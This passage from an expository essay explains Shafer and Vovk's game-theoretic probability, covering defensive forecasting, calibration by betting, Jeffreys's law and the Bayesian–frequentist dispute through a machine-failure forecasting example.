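Betting also helps with an old difficulty for frequentists. Jacob Bernoulli proved that the share of events in a long series of independent trials is very probably close to their probability. As Shafer points out, that statement contains two probabilities. If "very probably" also refers to a frequency, we need a series of such series to explain it, and then a series of those. Many statisticians who call themselves frequentists avoid this regress with *Cournot's principle*, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. It states that an event of very small probability, chosen in advance, will not happen. In Shafer and Vovk's betting version, a sceptic will not multiply his capital by a large factor.

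Frequencies then follow from the game. Let the error of a forecast be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Suppose the sceptic plans to bet for N rounds, and in each one buys 2S/N tickets, where S is the sum of the errors so far. If S is negative, he sells tickets instead. Vovk shows that he never goes into debt and ends with at least

**N × (average error)²**

If 10,000 forecasts are too low by 10 percentage points on average, this strategy turns $1 into at least $100. So either the forecasts roughly match the share of events, or the sceptic can discredit them. This is true of every sequence of outcomes, whether or not the events are independent, and even if the forecaster gives a different probability each time.

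### Forecasts that are sure to pass

A forecaster would like to know in advance that she will pass. Oakes's result, mentioned earlier, seems to rule this out, since no fixed forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence. The idea of the proof is that an opponent who knows the rule can work out the next forecast from the past and choose the outcome to contradict it. In the earlier example, where a breakdown happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%, a sceptic can buy one ticket whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents in every round.

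In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can escape the opponent by drawing her forecast at random, provided that he has to fix the outcome before he sees the draw. A simple version uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The engineer keeps a running total of her errors for each forecast. The total for 0% can't be negative and the total for 100% can't be positive, so unless one of the totals is zero, the total must change from positive to negative between two neighbouring forecasts.

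Suppose those neighbours are 30%, with a total of +2, and 40%, with a total of −1. She then says 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. A breakdown would increase the error at 30% and reduce the error at 40%, and a day without one would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects almost cancel on average, whether or not there is a breakdown. Her totals therefore grow much more slowly than the number of days, apart from a small error due to the gaps between the forecasts. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) notes that some results of this kind need very little randomness.

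*Defensive forecasting*, by Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer, restricts the sceptic instead. Before he hears the forecast, he must announce how many tickets, S(p), he would buy at each price p. His plan must also be continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps as the price changes. The forecaster then chooses her forecast as follows:

- If S(p) is positive at every price, she says 1. The sceptic pays a full dollar for each ticket, so he can't gain.
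- If S(p) is negative at every price, she says 0. The sceptic gives his tickets away.
- Otherwise, she picks a price at which S(p) is zero, and he doesn't trade.

The sceptic never makes money, whatever the outcomes. Oakes's result still holds, because the strategy that exploited the fixed rule jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents. If that sceptic had to switch gradually, there would be a price near 50 cents at which he traded nothing, and the forecaster could name it. Drawing forecasts at random has a similar effect. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* derives the randomised result from the continuous one by smoothing the jumps in the sceptic's strategy.

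To use this method, a forecaster starts from a test that she wants to pass and turns it into a rule for making forecasts. In Shafer's example, the test looks for miscalibration near each price. With past forecasts pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the sceptic's plan is

S(p) = sum of e^(−C(p − pᵢ)²) × (yᵢ − pᵢ)

where a larger C gives more weight to past forecasts close to p. Suppose the engineer has said 20% on five days and 60% on five others, and there were two breakdowns in each group. Her errors add up to +1 at 20% and −1 at 60%. They balance at 40%, so that is her next forecast.

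She can also give more weight to past cases whose readings resemble today's, which helps make her forecasts accurate for each kind of machine. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys such methods and relates them to outcome indistinguishability, the earlier test with simulated outcomes. Researchers continue to work on them, for example in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026).

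### How much does passing show?

If a method passes a test on every possible sequence, passing can't show that its predictions reflect anything about machines. Shafer accepts this. In his view, good probabilities come from an accurate account of past cases and don't require foresight.

Passing a weak test may not even make the forecasts useful. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* points out that forecasts can be calibrated at every score and accurate on average for every kind of case, yet fail when we look at both together. Suppose a fleet has 100 machines of each make at each score, with these failure rates:

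| | Score of 10% | Score of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Make A | 20% | 20% |
| Make B | 0% | 40% |

Both scores are calibrated, and the average score for each make matches its failure rate of 20%. But the scores give the engineer no information about which machines of make A will fail, and they understate the difference between the safe and risky machines of make B.

The guarantee also protects the forecaster only against plans that she knows before she announces her forecast. A sceptic with a plan she didn't anticipate, such as one based on hearing a bearing squeal, may still beat her. Passing the test is stronger evidence of good forecasting when more such sceptics have tried and failed to beat her.

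Shafer (2010), in *Betting interpretations of probability*, distinguishes forecasts made with feedback from forecasts made without it. A method that predicts one step at a time, with each outcome known before the next forecast, can be useful in practice but "tells us nothing about phenomena", whereas we do learn something from a theory that correctly predicts a long series of events in advance. If the engineer leaves her classifier unchanged for a year and no sceptic can beat it, she has evidence that the link between readings and failures is stable. If she recalibrates it after every outcome, the same success may show only that she corrects her mistakes promptly.

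Her feedback is slow in any case. If she makes a new 30-day forecast every day, she will make many more before she learns whether the first was right. Vovk deals with the delay by treating the tickets as futures contracts, whose price changes whenever the forecaster revises the probability. A sceptic who buys a ticket at 17 cents on Monday can sell it on Tuesday if the forecast has risen to 25%, without waiting to see whether the machine fails. He can also profit from any predictable drift in the forecasts.

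But guarantees about decisions become much weaker when feedback is slow. Vovk considers someone who always takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecasts, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose we want this person's average loss to be at most 0.1 above that of any other strategy, unless a sceptic can multiply his capital by 100. If each loss depends only on the next day's outcome, Vovk's bound requires about 3,700 days. If it depends on the next 30 days, the bound is 900 times as long, or about 3.3 million days. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Vovk has continued this work in a 2025 paper, listed in the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*, that restates the underlying law of large numbers in standard probability theory.

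### Why surviving forecasters must agree

Bets can discredit forecasts but can't prove them right, so two forecasters who disagree might both survive. Vovk proves that this can't continue for long if their forecasts remain far apart. Suppose one says p and the other says q, and let

H = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))

This is 1 if they agree and less than 1 if they don't. A sceptic who starts with $1 against each forecaster can make sure that

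**√(capital against one × capital against the other) = product of 1/H over all the events**

The sceptic does this by betting against both forecasters as if the true probability lay between p and q. Each outcome helps one forecaster, but the sceptic's gain against the other more than makes up for it. If one forecaster always says 50% and the other 80%, 1/H is about 1.054, and the product of 1/H over the events passes 100 after 88 events. The sceptic then has more than $100 against at least one of them, whatever the outcomes were.

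Vovk calls this a version of *Jeffreys's law*. The engineer can use it to choose between two calibrated forecasters. One gives every machine in her fleet a 5% chance of failure, and the other gives 17.4% or 1.3%, depending on the score. Checking overall calibration can't tell them apart. But among the 230 machines given 17.4%, of which 40 fail, the sceptic's strategy turns $1 into about $15 million against the forecaster who gives 5%, while he loses almost everything against the other. He wins because he can use one forecaster's numbers to decide when to bet against the other. Unlike the reconciliation procedure described earlier, which corrects two models on a shared sample, Jeffreys's law doesn't correct either forecaster and requires no sample from a population.

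The law also has a converse. If two forecasters always give nearly the same probabilities and a sceptic makes $10,000 betting against one of them, another sceptic can make nearly $100 betting against the other. *Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) extends the law to forecasters who state probabilities for the entire future at every step. Their forecasts converge unless a sceptic can discredit at least one of the forecasters.

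Vovk uses these results to explain how something close to objective probability can emerge from opinions. He calls probabilities *intersubjective* if several people share them, and *impersonal* if they come from a written rule that anyone can apply. An impersonal probability approaches an objective one if the rule makes clear when it applies and has survived serious attempts to bet against it. One of his examples is the rule that the son of a carrier of red-green colour blindness has a probability of 1/2 of being colour-blind, whether or not his father is. The rule applies only once we know that the mother is a carrier, so it doesn't require a probability that she is one.

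Vovk knows of no personal or group opinions that deserve to be called objective, because people's forecasts can suddenly get worse. A classifier with fixed, published weights meets his definition of impersonal, but it is harder to argue that its probabilities are nearly objective. The engineer's 17.4%, for example, depends on a base rate that could change with next year's maintenance budget, and it has been tested only on her own fleet.

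### Does the game settle the dispute?

Shafer's *How the game-theoretic foundation for probability resolves the Bayesian vs. frequentist standoff* (2020) claims, in the abstract listed by the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group, that the game can generalise frequentist inference into another way of using betting, alongside Bayesian inference. Shafer had been more modest in *Q&A for Glenn Shafer* (2019), where he called the game-theoretic picture "a complement, and sometimes an alternative" to the established theory.

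The claim is convincing for comparing forecasters, where the Bayesian's evidence and the frequentist's test statistic are the same number. Shafer (2008) also justifies Bayes' rule without mentioning anyone's beliefs. *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment* argues that if nobody can get rich by betting at a set of prices, nobody can get rich at the updated prices either. For example, the mechanic reports wear in 60% of failing machines and 20% of the others. If 5% of machines fail, a ticket that pays $1 for "wear and failure" should cost 3 cents, and one that pays $1 for "wear" should cost 22 cents. After a report of wear, Bayes' rule therefore prices a $1 ticket on failure at 3/22 of a dollar, or 13.6 cents.

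A sceptic can make the equivalent trade before the inspection. He buys one ticket on "wear and failure" and sells 3/22 of a ticket on "wear", at no net cost. If the mechanic reports wear, the sceptic owes 13.6 cents and holds a ticket on failure, just as if he had bought it then at the updated price. If the mechanic doesn't report wear, both tickets are worthless. So any profit he could make from the updated price was already available at the original prices. The argument holds only if he learns nothing else that would help him bet. Shafer admits that in practice people always learn more and have to judge the rest irrelevant.

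A subjective Bayesian may still doubt that she needs a sceptic. In 1955 de Finetti accepted that people should act as if events of extremely small probability will not happen, but he called this a tautology in his theory, because a person's probability is defined by how that person acts. On his view, the sceptic's winnings can't make a coherent opinion wrong. A Bayesian may still change her mind because of them, but only if she had already given some probability to a rival forecaster who would have done better. Frequentists who adopt the game also give something up, because a probability becomes a betting price that nobody has managed to beat, and frequencies are only one of its consequences.

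The more serious limit is that the game requires a series of events. Shafer says that once people agree on a sequence in which to place the current case, defensive forecasting can produce valid forecasts without further assumptions. But the engineer could place her machine in a sequence of all machines, of machines of the same make, or of that machine's own past months, and she can't find out which to choose by betting within one of them. This is the reference class problem again. When no sequence is the obvious choice, Shafer thinks we must go outside probability theory and weigh the evidence.

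For that task he recommends the Dempster–Shafer theory, which he helped create. In this theory, the degrees of belief in "yes" and "no" need not add up to 1. In one of his examples, two independent witnesses, each with a 70% probability of being reliable, contradict each other about whether he paid his coffee dues. Once the possibility that both are reliable is ruled out, the theory gives a belief of 41% to each answer and leaves 18% uncommitted. For an isolated event like this, a Bayesian would want a prior to divide up the 18%, while a frequentist would want to know how often witnesses like these turn out to be right.
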